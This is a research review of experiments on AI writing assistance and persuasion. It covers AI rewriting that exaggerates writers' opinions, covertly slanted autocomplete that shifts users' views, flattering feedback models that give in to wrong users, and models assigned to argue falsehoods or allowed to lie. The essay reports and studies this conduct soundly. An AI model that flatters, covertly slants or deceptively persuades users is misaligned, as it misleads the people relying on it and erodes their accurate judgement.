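The increase in apparent confidence also varied widely between writers. It was 18.3 points for those whose own paragraphs seemed relatively unconfident, but only 2.6 for those whose paragraphs already seemed confident. Writers who are unsure for good reason are therefore most likely to end up with a text that sounds too certain.

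Giving the model more input from the writer reduced the distortion but did not remove it. Across 20 rating scales, the average change was 10.5 points when the model saw only the writer's numerical rating, 6.0 when it had to improve a complete paragraph, and 4.8 when it had to rewrite one.

### Three attempted remedies

Most writers did not want AI to make them seem more extreme, so Röttger and colleagues looked for ways to prevent it. They first tested warnings on 669 new writers. Some had to acknowledge a warning before editing and again before choosing a version. One warning said that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own.

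With another 769 writers, the researchers added an instruction telling the model about the problem and asking it to preserve the writer's stance. Apparent extremity increased by 6.2 points with the instruction and 7.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Röttger and colleagues cut the increase in extremity to 3.4 points with a more elaborate method. They trained one program to predict how extreme readers would find an AI paragraph, and another to predict, from the writer's list of reasons, how extreme readers would find the writer's own paragraph. The AI then wrote several paragraphs, and the system picked the one whose predicted extremity was closest to the prediction for the writer's own.

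Writers liked the selected paragraphs less, preferring the AI's version in 48.8 percent of cases, down from 58.9 percent. These paragraphs had also lost some of the added clarity and confidence, which writers had welcomed. Readers who find a writer confident and clear also tend to find them extreme, so it is difficult to reduce one impression without weakening the others. A company that wants people to like its writing assistant has little reason to select paragraphs this way.

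The distortion also affects readers' opinions. In a later experiment with 7,996 readers, paragraphs written with AI moved readers 1.4 points further towards the paragraph's position than the writers' own paragraphs did. The difference was 2.9 points where AI had changed readers' impressions the most, and there was no clear difference where it had changed them the least.

### Why one study finds neutrality and the other extremity

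The most likely reason for the conflicting results is that the models were given different tasks. Röttger and colleagues always told the model which side the writer was on, even if only with a number, which would lead it to argue for that side. Heavy users in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues could ask the model for ideas before they had taken a side, and the model could then list arguments for both.

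The topics also differ. A proposal such as compulsory vaccination lends itself to a yes or no answer, whereas many people believe the answer to "Does money lead to happiness?" is "up to a point", which a judge could easily classify as neutral. Length may also matter, since a paragraph of 100 to 150 words has less room for the other side than a full essay.

Abdulhai and colleagues counted essays that took no side, while Röttger and colleagues averaged readers' ratings of how strong the writers' opinions seemed. Both measures can rise at once. Suppose readers rate ten writers' agreement with a proposal at 60 on a scale where 50 is neutral. If AI rewriting moves three of those ratings to 50 and seven to 70, the number of neutral essays rises from zero to three, and the average distance from neutral rises from 10 points to 14.

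The choice of model probably explains less than the kind of task. The three models that Röttger and colleagues tested changed readers' impressions in the same direction on nearly every measure, and one of them was a larger relative of the model in the essay study. But neither study gave the same writers both kinds of task, so the effect of the task is still a guess. The increase in extremity is the better established of the two results, because the sample was much larger and the writers did not choose their own groups.

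### When the writer's own view changes

The findings so far concern changes to the text, which may leave the writer's belief unchanged. Experiments with autocomplete, which suggests how a sentence might continue, show that belief can change too. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had secretly instructed to argue that social media is either good or bad.

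Independent judges labelled each sentence of the posts, and the writers later answered a survey about their own views.

| Suggestions | Sentences arguing that social media is good | Writers who later said it is good |
|---|---|---|
| Argued that it is bad | 18% | 26% |
| None | 28% | 35% |
| Argued that it is good | 45% | 45% |

The posts moved by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how much people normally differ), more than the writers' attitudes, which moved by about a fifth of one. Laziness explains only part of the shift in the posts. Writers composed 63 percent of their sentences entirely by themselves, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the task wrote posts that leaned towards the model's side.

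Few of the writers noticed the model's slant. Even when its suggestions opposed their view, 52 percent called them balanced and reasonable. Only 30 percent disagreed, compared with 10 percent when the suggestions supported their view.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, several from the same team, repeated the idea with newer models in 2026. According to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 participants in the first experiment wrote about standardised tests in schools. Suggestions in favour of testing moved people's attitudes by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, compared with people who wrote alone. The second experiment, with 1,097 participants, covered topics such as the death penalty and fracking. The researchers had measured opinions weeks earlier, so they could see that individuals' views had shifted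 while the control group's had not.

In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants about the bias in the suggestions before they wrote, and told others afterwards. Neither message reduced the shift.

The evidence that the change in the text caused the change in belief is weaker. In the first experiment, attitudes also shifted among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggested words. These people were self-selected, like the heavy users in the essay study, but that probably doesn't explain the shift, because Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions. Those who accepted none should therefore have started further from its view. Reading the suggestions may be enough to influence someone.

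However, suggestions that appeared during writing had a stronger effect than a list of the same arguments shown beforehand, so the act of writing seems to contribute to the effect. People may adjust their view to fit what they have written, or infer their view from it. The arguments may also be fresher in their minds. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) proposes that writers take up a suggested idea and then support it with their own experiences and reasons, though the research was not designed to prove cause and effect.

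These experiments measured only short-term effects, and the researchers deliberately made the models one-sided. Mara's critic doesn't favor a side. If it keeps raising doubts and she keeps adding them to her column, she could become less sure of a true claim in the same way, but the experiments didn't test suggestions that only added hedges.

### Hedging can change in either direction

AI revision can make claims bolder or more cautious, so a writer can't correct for it by always adjusting in the same direction. When asked to fix grammar, Claude Haiku removed a "perhaps" and GPT-5-mini added a "likely". In its edit of the sceptical essay, GPT-5-mini added a sentence near the beginning saying that the risks and costs of the cars outweigh the benefits, but weakened the verdict at the end. Someone who only checked whether the whole essay sounded more or less confident could miss both changes.

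The request seems to influence whether a model makes a text more or less confident. Asking a model to defend a research paragraph against reviewers added doubts, while asking it to express a political opinion made the writer seem more certain. A writer who alternates between "what is wrong with this?" and "make this better" might therefore see the text become less confident and then more confident again without learning anything new about the subject.

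Writers are unlikely to notice all of this by reading the new version and asking whether they agree with it. Participants in the political experiment checked the text this way and left more than three quarters of the paragraphs unchanged. The warnings that failed told people in general terms that AI tends to distort opinions or that its suggestions were biased, without pointing to the sentence where "will" had become "likely". Williams-Ceci told Dolan that, to work, warnings might need to appear next to the biased suggestions while people are writing.

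## Writers and reviewers who get AI comments and revise for themselves

Writers who get only comments from a model make every change themselves, whereas those whose text it rewrites have to notice and undo each change they don't want. Essay writers who consulted a model without letting it write produced essays much like those of people without AI, but they had chosen to work that way. Several recent trials give better evidence because researchers decided at random who got which comments.

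### Four styles of feedback on the same emails

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, 198 people each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about a noisy neighbor. They wrote first drafts alone, asked GPT-5.4-mini for feedback at least twice and made every change themselves. They averaged about three exchanges with the model per email.

Each participant got one of four versions of the model. The objective version was instructed to point out errors directly and to change its view only for a good reason. The default version had no instructions about its manner. The mildly flattering version was instructed to affirm people before gently raising any concern, and the strongly flattering version was instructed never to tell them they were wrong. A second model graded every draft from 0 to 5 in half-point steps, with no information about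 which version the writer had used or whether the draft was first or last.

| Feedback style | Average gain in score | Words added | Final score compared with default (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 0.337 | 14.7 | +0.03 (−0.13 to +0.18) |
| Default | 0.285 | 8.9 | – |
| Mildly flattering | 0.316 | 6.7 | +0.04 (−0.12 to +0.20) |
| Strongly flattering | 0.239 | 8.8 | +0.04 (−0.11 to +0.19) |

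The average gain of 0.3 points is what we would see if six in ten emails rose by half a point and the rest stayed the same. People with the objective version added about eight more words than people with the mildly flattering one, but their final emails were not detectably better. (The last column adjusts for the quality of the first draft, so a style with a small gain can still come out level.)

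The study detected no difference between feedback styles, but that doesn't show that style is unimportant. According to the intervals, emails written with objective feedback could be anywhere from 0.13 points worse to 0.18 points better than those written with the default. An advantage of 0.18 points would be more than half the average gain. The study does make it unlikely that any of the other styles doubles the default's benefit.

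The task may also have hidden a difference between the versions, because a complaint about headphones contains no disputed facts and a critic that gives in to a mistaken writer does little harm. When the researchers gave the same four versions factual questions and kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up right 82 percent of the time and the strongly flattering one 9 percent. Giving in would matter much more for a column like Mara's.

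Everyone in the email study got feedback, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the comments and how much from rereading the draft. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) describes an earlier trial in which 459 tenth-grade students learning English revised argumentative essays, some with comments from GPT-3.5 and the others with only an instruction to revise. The comments improved the revisions by 0.19 standard deviations, a small effect, though newer models may do better.

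### Better essays without better understanding

A writer can act on a comment without learning anything from it. Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, using an economics course with 354 students. The students revised two essays after getting comments from teaching assistants. For one essay the assistants wrote the comments on their own, and for the other they saw AI suggestions they could use, edit or ignore.

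The AI-assisted comments led to revisions that were half a standard deviation better, enough to move an average student to about the 70th percentile. But the two groups showed no difference in knowledge on a test after the revision.

One essay discussed only how a tax affects consumers, and the AI suggested asking who bears the burden of the tax. A student could improve the essay by adding "producers too" without understanding why. The AI drew its suggestions from the course's grading rubric, so adding such missing points would raise the grade. The test may have missed a small gain in knowledge, but the improvement in the essays was large enough to detect easily.

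### Comments on peer reviews

Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, studied reviewers who had already written down their judgements. They took 44,831 reviews of papers submitted to the ICLR 2025 conference and randomly chose about half to get AI comments. A system built on Claude Sonnet 3.5 checked those reviews for vague criticism, questions already answered in the paper, and unprofessional remarks. It commented once on each of 18,946 reviews, and the reviewers were free to ignore the comments.

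Of the reviewers who got comments, 26.6 percent updated their reviews, compared with 9.4 percent in the control group. The updated reviews grew by 80 words on average, but the comments may not have caused all of that growth. Reviewers who submitted early were more likely to update, and they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Among everyone assigned to get comments, including those who ignored them, reviews grew by 14 words more than in the control group, which is a fairer comparison.

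Two AI researchers blindly compared 100 of the updated reviews with the originals and preferred the updated version 89 percent of the time. These 100 came from reviewers who had followed more than 60 percent of their comments, so the result shows that following the comments usually improved a review, but not that reviews improved much overall. Reviewers adopted only 17.7 percent of all the comments, which fits people's general habit of discounting advice.

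Few reviewers changed their scores. Before the authors replied, 8.1 percent of those who got comments had changed at least one score, compared with 7.5 percent of the control group, and the average change in scores was no different. The conference accepted 32.3 percent of papers with at least one review assigned to get comments and 30.8 percent of the others. With roughly 7,700 and 3,900 papers in the two groups, the margin of error on that difference is about 1.8 percentage points either way. The comments may have had no effect on acceptance, or they may have raised it by as much as three percentage points.

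We can't conclude from this that reviewers' judgements withstand AI criticism, because the system did not criticise those judgements. It was not given the scores, and its instructions ruled out comments on them. Thakkar and colleagues designed it to help reviewers express their existing points better, not to suggest new ones.

### Polishing a judgement and changing it

A reviewer can polish a judgement, expressing the same view more clearly, or change it to a different view. One ICLR reviewer had complained that the authors tested their method only on classifying images. After the AI's comment, the reviewer polished this judgement by keeping the complaint word for word and adding two questions about how the method might work on other visual tasks.

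Other edits are harder to classify. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models, and the AI replied that the paper already had results for Llama 2. The reviewer then asked about Llama 3 on a particular dataset. We can't tell from the two versions of the review whether the reviewer had meant this all along, or had learned that the objection was mistaken and found a new one, leaving the overall verdict unchanged.

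Comments about wording can also change how firm a judgement sounds. The system's instructions included a sample review stating that a method would "NEVER" work well in high dimensions. The sample feedback was to avoid absolute statements and call this a concern. If the reviewer was only guessing, the hedge is an improvement. But the reviewer had given a technical reason, and the sample feedback does not address whether it is correct. If it is, the softer wording hides a justified conclusion.

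Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?*, surveyed 51 of the conference's reviewers and interviewed nine of them. Forty of the 51 had intended to revise, and 29 did. Of the 19 who described their edits, nine had added content, such as explanations or examples, and six had clarified the wording. One described the result as "Some language changes, but not my decisions". Another, who did not find the tool very useful, expanded their comments from about 200 words to 250.

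Reviewers who refused to revise mostly found the comments generic or redundant. One had asked authors for an extra experiment and explained why it was needed. The AI suggested also asking why they had not done it. Some reviewers felt their work was finished once they had submitted the review, and one attributed not revising to laziness.

The survey respondents were probably unusually engaged, because 57 percent of them had revised, about twice the share in the full trial. Reviewers may also like to think that no AI could influence their decisions. But the scores in the full trial, which don't depend on memory or self-image, also suggest that most of the revision was polishing.

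### Whether experience protects people

In the survey, more experienced reviewers were less likely to revise, with a correlation of −0.30. Chen and colleagues found no clear link between revising and several other characteristics, including age, career stage and attitude to AI. With that many tests on 51 people, one correlation of this size could easily be due to chance.

A much larger trial points the same way. *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) covered 31,020 papers that researchers had posted online in early 2024. The team emailed researchers AI feedback on half of the papers. Over the next month, researchers posted 44 revised versions per 1,000 papers in that half and 39 per 1,000 in the other. The number of revisions rose by about a fifth among early-career authors and among less-cited authors. Among more established authors, the effect was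 too small to distinguish from zero.

A clear effect in one group and an unclear one in another can arise by chance, so this result does not prove that the groups responded differently. The control group also got no email, so some authors who did get one may have revised only because it reminded them of the paper. In an exploratory analysis, the additional edits appeared to change the substance more often than the language, but the evidence was weak.

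Yaniv had also found that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more. But ignoring a comment protects a writer only if the comment is bad. Neither the survey nor the email trial checked each comment against the text it was about, so the experienced people who ignored comments may have avoided pointless edits or missed real faults. Established authors may also have had less to fix, because colleagues had already read their drafts.

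### Telling good comments from bad

In *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026), students in a data science course wrote a short research proposal, and GPT-4.1 gave each of them eight suggestions, four sound and four deliberately flawed. One flawed suggestion was to add a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another misinterpreted what a result would mean. The students decided which suggestions to accept, and the AI then made those changes. About half of the 129 students, chosen at random, had to write a reason for every decision.

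| | No reasons required | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% |
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Students who accepted all eight | 31% | 16% |

Students who did not have to give reasons accepted most of the flawed suggestions, even though an on-screen note warned that AI content can include mistakes. Those who accepted all eight suggestions typically took under a minute to decide. Requiring reasons reduced acceptance of flawed suggestions by 24 percentage points without making students reject more of the sound ones.

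The reasons students gave were often weak. One student accepted the fictitious references because "extra evidence always nice". Some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same phrase, "Not really necessary". Rejecting the suggestions was right, but the phrase doesn't show that these students had found the flaws. Students did better with the misinterpreted result, and most who rejected that suggestion correctly explained the error. The benefit may therefore come partly from slowing down, and writers may still need to know the subject to recognise bad advice.

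### What later rounds might do

The email study is the only one of these trials that put people through several rounds on the same text, and it compared only the first and last drafts. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* and the ICLR trial each involved a single revision. In *iRULER* (2026), participants revised short argumentative essays with AI feedback until they were satisfied, which is closer to how writers normally work. But other people had written the essays, so the participants had no position of their own to defend.

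Letting people stop when they like also makes it hard to measure what each round does. Those who continue to a fifth round may have had the weakest drafts or the highest standards, so their results can't be compared directly with those of people who stopped after one. Researchers would need to assign the number of rounds at random and score the draft after each round.

Until someone does that, the acceptance rates from the student experiment give a rough idea of the risk. Suppose Mara gets ten comments on her first draft, nine of them sound, and accepts them at the same rates as students who gave no reasons. She will accept about seven sound comments and probably the flawed one. If only five of the ten comments are sound by the third round, she will accept about four sound comments and three flawed ones. If she wrote down her reasons, she would accept about two flawed comments instead of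 three. The drop from nine sound comments to five is an assumption, but some decline is likely if Mara fixes the real faults first and then asks for ten more comments.

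## People who answer a question and then hear an AI's case

Mara can't measure harm and recovery rates herself, but experiments have measured them by having people answer a question, hear an AI's case and answer again. The harm rate is how often people give up a correct claim after hearing the case, and the recovery rate is how often they give up a wrong one.

### An AI's analysis of medical questions

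In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) gave questions from the US medical licensing exam to 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. The participants chose an answer and stated their confidence. They then read an analysis that one of eight language models had written in advance, and could revise. Over 939 trials, accuracy rose from 45.7 to 57.5 percent.

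On average across the models, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 2.81 percent of trials. Fewer than half the trials began with a right answer, so these switches happened in about 6 percent of the trials that did.

| Percent | Model's own accuracy | Trials that went from right to wrong | Trials that went from wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.4 | 0.0 | 20.0 |
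| GPT-5.1 | 86.7 | 2.4 | 25.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 85.1 | 3.7 | 22.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 2.7 | 10.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B (SFT version) | 50.0 | 6.6 | 15.1 |

Even the last model in the table, which got only half the questions right, helped participants more often than it harmed them. Like Mara's less well-informed colleague, they had started with more wrong answers than right ones, so the model had more opportunities to help than to harm.

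The analyses also made people more confident. Confidence rose in 35.9 percent of trials and fell in 5.1 percent. A critic that only lists faults might make people less confident.

It mattered whether the model had the right answer, but less than one might expect:

| Percent | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer was right | 36.4 | 5.6 | 87 |
| Model's answer was wrong | 17.4 | 10.3 | 63 |

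Some people corrected their answer after reading an analysis that reached the wrong conclusion. The analysis may have contained a useful fact, or they may have had second thoughts anyway. It is hard to tell which, because no one answered twice without reading an analysis.

People also gave up right answers when the model was right, which is stranger. The participants' explanations suggest how an analysis can mislead someone whatever its conclusion. One person answered a question about cervical cancer correctly, then took a phrase about the cell cycle in the analysis as a hint towards another option. On another question, about a patient with earwax who reported hearing well, a participant dropped the right answer after the AI remarked that the wax "may be contributing to undiagnosed hearing loss". Mara's critic can easily produce remarks like this, which are hard to rule out but have nothing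 in the case to support them.

Cheng and colleagues attribute such changes mainly to how models present information. In 58.9 percent of the explanations they could classify, people had deferred to the AI as an expert or reliable source. However, participants wrote these explanations after seeing the correct answer, so they may have been excusing a mistake.

### What the rates mean for someone who is usually right

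With the formula for repeated rounds, we can estimate how the same analyses would affect people who start from different levels of accuracy.

| Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Starting at 46 percent | Starting at 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer is right | +17.1 | −1.4 |
| Model's answer is wrong | +4.7 | −7.5 |

A person who is already right 90 percent of the time would lose accuracy in both cases, because 90 percent is above both break-even points. In practice, nobody knows in advance whether the model is right about a question. If the model is right 85 percent of the time, and is equally accurate on the questions the person got right and the ones they got wrong, the combined break-even accuracy is about 84 percent.

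This calculation assumes that rates measured on people who got fewer than half the questions right also hold for experts, which Cheng and colleagues did not test. Experts may be harder to talk out of a right answer because they know why it is right, but their few errors may also be harder to correct. A small difference in the rates could reverse the result. If the harm rate with a correct model were 2.8 percent instead of 5.6, with the same recovery rate, the break-even accuracy would be 93 percent and the expert would gain a little. The measured harm rates are also imprecise because they rest on about 30 spoiled answers.

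The study also didn't test repeated rounds. Each participant read one analysis per question, so we don't know whether a second would change as many of the remaining right answers to wrong ones as the first did.

### Students who chose what to discuss

Someone who is right 90 percent of the time could bring the critic only the claims they doubt, where their accuracy is probably below break-even.

In an experiment by Sheffer, Miron and colleagues (2025), reported in *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy*, medical students answered 50 questions on children's medicine, chose which ones to discuss with GPT-4 Turbo, and then answered all of them again. Their first answers were right 53.7 percent of the time on the questions they discussed, compared with 89.7 percent on those where the model gave no response. They were also much more confident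 in their first answers to the questions where the model gave no response.

The discussions made both partners more accurate. In 26 of the 30 student-model pairs, the student was the weaker partner at first. The weaker partner's accuracy on the discussed questions rose from 52.6 to 81.5 percent, and the stronger partner's rose from 76.8 to 82.7 percent. The students can't simply have copied the model's first answers, because they ended up more accurate than those answers.

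Answering twice probably doesn't explain much of the gain. In another experiment in the same paper, medical students answered questions twice without discussion, and their accuracy rose from 76.6 to 77.3 percent. The evidence that conversation helps more than simply seeing an answer is weaker. When students saw the model's answer but did not properly discuss it, their accuracy also rose, from 76.7 to 90.8 percent. But the students chose which questions to discuss, and the model was right more often on those they didn't, so the gains with and without discussion aren't comparable.

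Two of the conversations that Sheffer and colleagues reproduce looked much the same but ended differently. In one, a student who was unsure and wrong challenged the model, which conceded a point but kept its answer. The student adopted that answer, which was correct. In the other, the student had the right answer, and the model gave a wrong one with the highest possible confidence. The student gave in and became more confident than before. Neither student could have known from the conversation whether to give in.

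### Arguments for true and false answers

In both medical experiments, the models answered as well as they could. To find out how well people resist a bad argument, researchers have to assign the AI a side.

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people take a quiz of ten two-option questions on trivia, illusions and forecasts. Some people took the quiz alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant. The researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer on each question. Quiz takers could earn money for correct answers, and human persuaders for successful persuasion.

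| Quiz takers' accuracy (percent) | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0 | 62.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4 | 55.1 |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 percent right. Compared with that baseline, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for a falsehood. The human persuaders moved it by 7.8 points in each direction. A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 and partly different questions gave similar results, with a gain of 8.3 points and a loss of 17.5.

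Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 88.6 percent of the time when it was true and 45.7 percent when it was false. Most of them would have chosen the true answer anyway, so a comparison with people who worked alone is more informative about their judgement. People who worked alone got 70.2 percent of answers right and 29.8 percent wrong. Claude's true arguments removed 12.2 points of that error, or 41 percent of it, while its false arguments removed 15.1 points of the correct answers, or 22 percent of them. So people gave up right answers about half as readily as wrong ones, but false arguments still had the larger effect in points because more than twice as many answers were right to begin with.

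By these figures, Claude would have to argue for the truth more than 55 percent of the time to leave the quiz takers better off, if its arguments stayed equally persuasive. A critic that finds fault with every claim could easily fall short of this. If eight of Mara's ten claims are right, it opposes the truth eight times out of ten. The comparison is too harsh on critics that object only to a detail or ask for a source, since they aren't arguing that the claim is false. But it shows why an adviser who always disagrees is risky for someone who is mostly right.

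Liu and colleagues also looked for features of Claude's messages that might explain its advantage over human persuaders. Claude used more words of extreme certainty, such as "completely", and participants were more likely to go along with persuaders who used more of them. Hedges made no clear difference. This analysis was exploratory and only counted words, so something else that accompanied the certainty may have persuaded participants.

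### Looking things up after hearing the AI's answer

Mara can check an objection before acting on it, which ought to protect her from false ones. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well such checking works in *Confirmation bias*. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 difficult questions on law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. The freelancers stated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched each question online for about 20 minutes without AI. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. It was right on 75 percent of the questions.

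After the research, the freelancers became more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. They were right about 74 percent of the time, no better than the model. A separate group of ten people who did the research without seeing any AI answer scored 73 percent. Two of those ten did better than all 106 people in the main experiment, but the group is too small to show that seeing the AI's answer kept people in the main experiment from doing better.

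Recchia and colleagues think that people became surer of the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. In one question, the AI had to choose between two Lojban translations of "I could do nothing but cry". A person could confirm the AI's reading of "At the funeral" and feel reassured, even though both options contained those words. Another possible explanation is that the model was wrong on questions where easily found sources were also misleading, so some of the extra confidence may have come from reasonable judgments based on bad evidence.

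The freelancers showed some discernment, since their confidence rose less when the AI was wrong. Half of them also received a list of research questions from the same model, but the list did not make them more accurate. Experts thought only about 40 percent of the questions would be useful.

If Mara reads an objection first and then searches for studies that support it, she may make the same mistake in the critic's favor. A search that starts from the original question, such as how income and happiness are related, is less likely to favor either side.

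In another experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people question a model instead of researching online. People moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, but they moved further when it was right. Someone who started out undecided would typically have ended up about 82 percent sure of the answer if it was right and 69 percent sure if it was wrong.

The half of participants who first read the AI's arguments for both possible answers were more accurate on the questions the AI got wrong. That is encouraging for a writer who asks for the best case for her claim as well as the best case against it. But the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the benefit was too small to produce a clear overall gain. Reading both sides also slightly worsened people's Brier scores, probably because trusting a model that is right three times out of four works fairly well.

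Longer conversations don't necessarily produce better answers. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed data that Samuel Bowman and colleagues published in 2022 and found that people did worse on factual questions when they had more than one exchange with the model. The extra exchanges may not have caused the errors, since people probably asked the model more about questions they found hard. Recchia and colleagues did not find this pattern in their own experiment.

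### Whether people learn to discount a bad critic

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (November 2026) tests whether people notice when an AI is often wrong and stop listening to it. Participants first answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the AI argued only for right answers with some people and only for wrong answers with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. Some people learned the correct answer after every conversation, while others never did.

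| Percent who gave up their answer in the fifth conversation | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure of their answer, told the results | 95 | 61 |
| Unsure of their answer, not told | 90 | 89 |
| Sure and right, told the results | 67 | 21 |
| Sure and right, not told | 38 | 48 |

People who learned the results trusted the bad adviser less. Among people who didn't, four wrong arguments in a row made no clear difference, since the gap between 38 and 48 percent could be due to chance. Even after learning the results, most people who were unsure of their answer still followed an AI that had just been wrong four times.

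Showing people that an AI has been right can also make them more likely to accept its next mistake. Among people who were sure of a right answer, 67 percent gave it up when the AI disagreed, if they had seen it proved right four times. When the AI had been equally accurate but nobody had told them, 38 percent did.

In the second experiment, where nobody learned the results, participants reported that the AI that had always been right made fewer mistakes than the one that had always been wrong, yet they followed both equally often. The researchers suggest that people may be confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

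Liu and colleagues found more learning. Claude began about 13 points more persuasive than the human persuaders, but this lead shrank by about a point with each question, mainly because compliance with its false arguments fell. That compliance dropped about 1.6 points per question, or some 14 points between the first question and the tenth. Compliance showed no clear decline for Claude's true arguments or for the human persuaders' arguments.

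People may have become wary after catching Claude in a mistake. They went along with Claude 60.5 percent of the time after a question on which they had stayed at least 80 percent confident in the right answer despite its arguments, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise. Those people may have been more sceptical or knowledgeable to begin with, though the same comparison showed no difference for human persuaders. People might also have tired of Claude's repetitive style, but that should have made them resist its true arguments more as well.

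The two studies may disagree because their questions differed. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers could answer 70 percent of the questions correctly on their own, so they often knew enough to catch a false argument. In the other study, people got only about half the questions right, and 45 percent of their answers given with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong, so feeling sure of an answer gave them little reason to distrust an AI that contradicted it. The quiz takers also had money at stake, while participants in the other study earned nothing extra for being right.

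Mara probably knows more about her subject than either group knew about theirs, but nobody tells her which of her critic's objections are right. She finds out only when she checks one against a source, as she did in the first round. If she accepts the next ten without checking, she will learn almost nothing about how good the critic is.

### When people can tell good objections from bad

In the experiments on bad advisers, people's ability to tell true arguments from false ones depended on how confident they had been. The researchers pooled conversations in which the AI's past record could not distort the comparison, and estimated how often it persuaded people who disagreed with it:

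| Percent who gave up their answer | Their answer was right | Their answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent confident at first | 82 | 83 |
| 90 percent confident at first | 60 | 77 |

People who were 50 percent confident gave up right and wrong answers at almost the same rate. They resisted so little that their final accuracy depends mostly on how often the AI is right. People who were 90 percent confident did better, but still gave up most of their right answers. Treating the figures in the second row as harm and recovery rates gives a break-even accuracy of 56 percent for someone facing an AI that always disagrees.

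These rates are far higher than those for the medical questions, and they are close to a worst case because the AI was told to persuade people as effectively as it could and was allowed to say false things. An ordinary AI critic is less persistent and more honest. But a writer who keeps asking an AI what is wrong with a correct sentence also gets an objection every time.

People also need an argument they can examine to tell a true answer from a false one. Some participants saw only a hint stating the supposedly correct answer. Without feedback, they abandoned their own answer slightly more often for a false hint (32 percent) than for a true one (25 percent). People who could talk to the AI switched in 81 percent of cases when it argued for a true answer and 48 percent when it argued for a false one. Conversation made the AI more persuasive, but it also helped people notice some of its bad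 arguments.

One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. An AI assigned to argue for day 5 conceded in 54 percent of conversations. Few objections to a newspaper column are as easy to refute as the day 5 answer, and the AI almost never conceded on most of the other questions.

Participants who rated their expertise higher got more questions right at first, but the AI persuaded them just as often as it persuaded others. Those who said they enjoy thinking hard were somewhat more resistant. Most participants were students judging their own knowledge, so the finding about expertise may not apply to real experts.

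A writer can therefore expect to recognise a bad objection mainly when it contradicts specific facts she knows or gives reasons she can check. On claims she is unsure of, she will end up about as accurate as her critic. The students in Sheffer and colleagues' study gained so much on the questions they were unsure of because the model was right on three quarters of them. If the model had usually been wrong, the same willingness to change their minds would have led them to abandon many correct answers.

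## Belief change turn by turn in conversations with AI

The medical and quiz experiments compared people's answers before and after they heard an AI's case. Ratings of belief after every message show when people change their minds and whether later messages have any further effect.

### A rating after every message

Moore and colleagues had 84 people in the United States discuss the claim "Social media are making people stupid" with GPT-5, and asked them for a rating from 0 to 100 after every message. The AI opposed each person's starting view in four messages of at most 300 characters, enough for an argument or two.

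A computer then sorted the 84 sequences of ratings into two groups. The 44 people in the first group ended an average of 4 points closer to the AI's side, while the 40 in the second ended 44 points closer. The second group moved a long way early on, then moved partly back and settled. For example, someone in this group might have gone from 85 to 30 after two messages and finished at 40.

The split is less firm than it sounds, because the researchers set the procedure to find two groups, and it would have found two even if people ranged smoothly from immovable to easily swayed. Part of the drift back may also be chance. People's ratings vary a little each time they give them, so someone who happens to give an extreme rating early will probably give a milder one next. A group with large early movements will contain many such people.

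People who agreed strongly with the claim at the start were more likely to be in the group that moved a lot. This may only be because they had more room to move. Someone who starts at 95 can fall by 95 points, while someone who starts at 50 can move at most 50 in either direction.

If writers respond to a critic in the same way, most of the change in their confidence will come in the first round or two. But we can't tell whether the change is an improvement, because the claim has no established correct answer. The drift back may have reversed an early mistake or undone part of a correction.

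The AI's instructions also required it to argue only for its assigned side, without hedging, and allowed it to lie, so it was not assessing the claim. It would have told a person who started at 20 that social media do make people stupid. The early movement therefore shows how fast people respond to a one-sided case, not how fast they learn.

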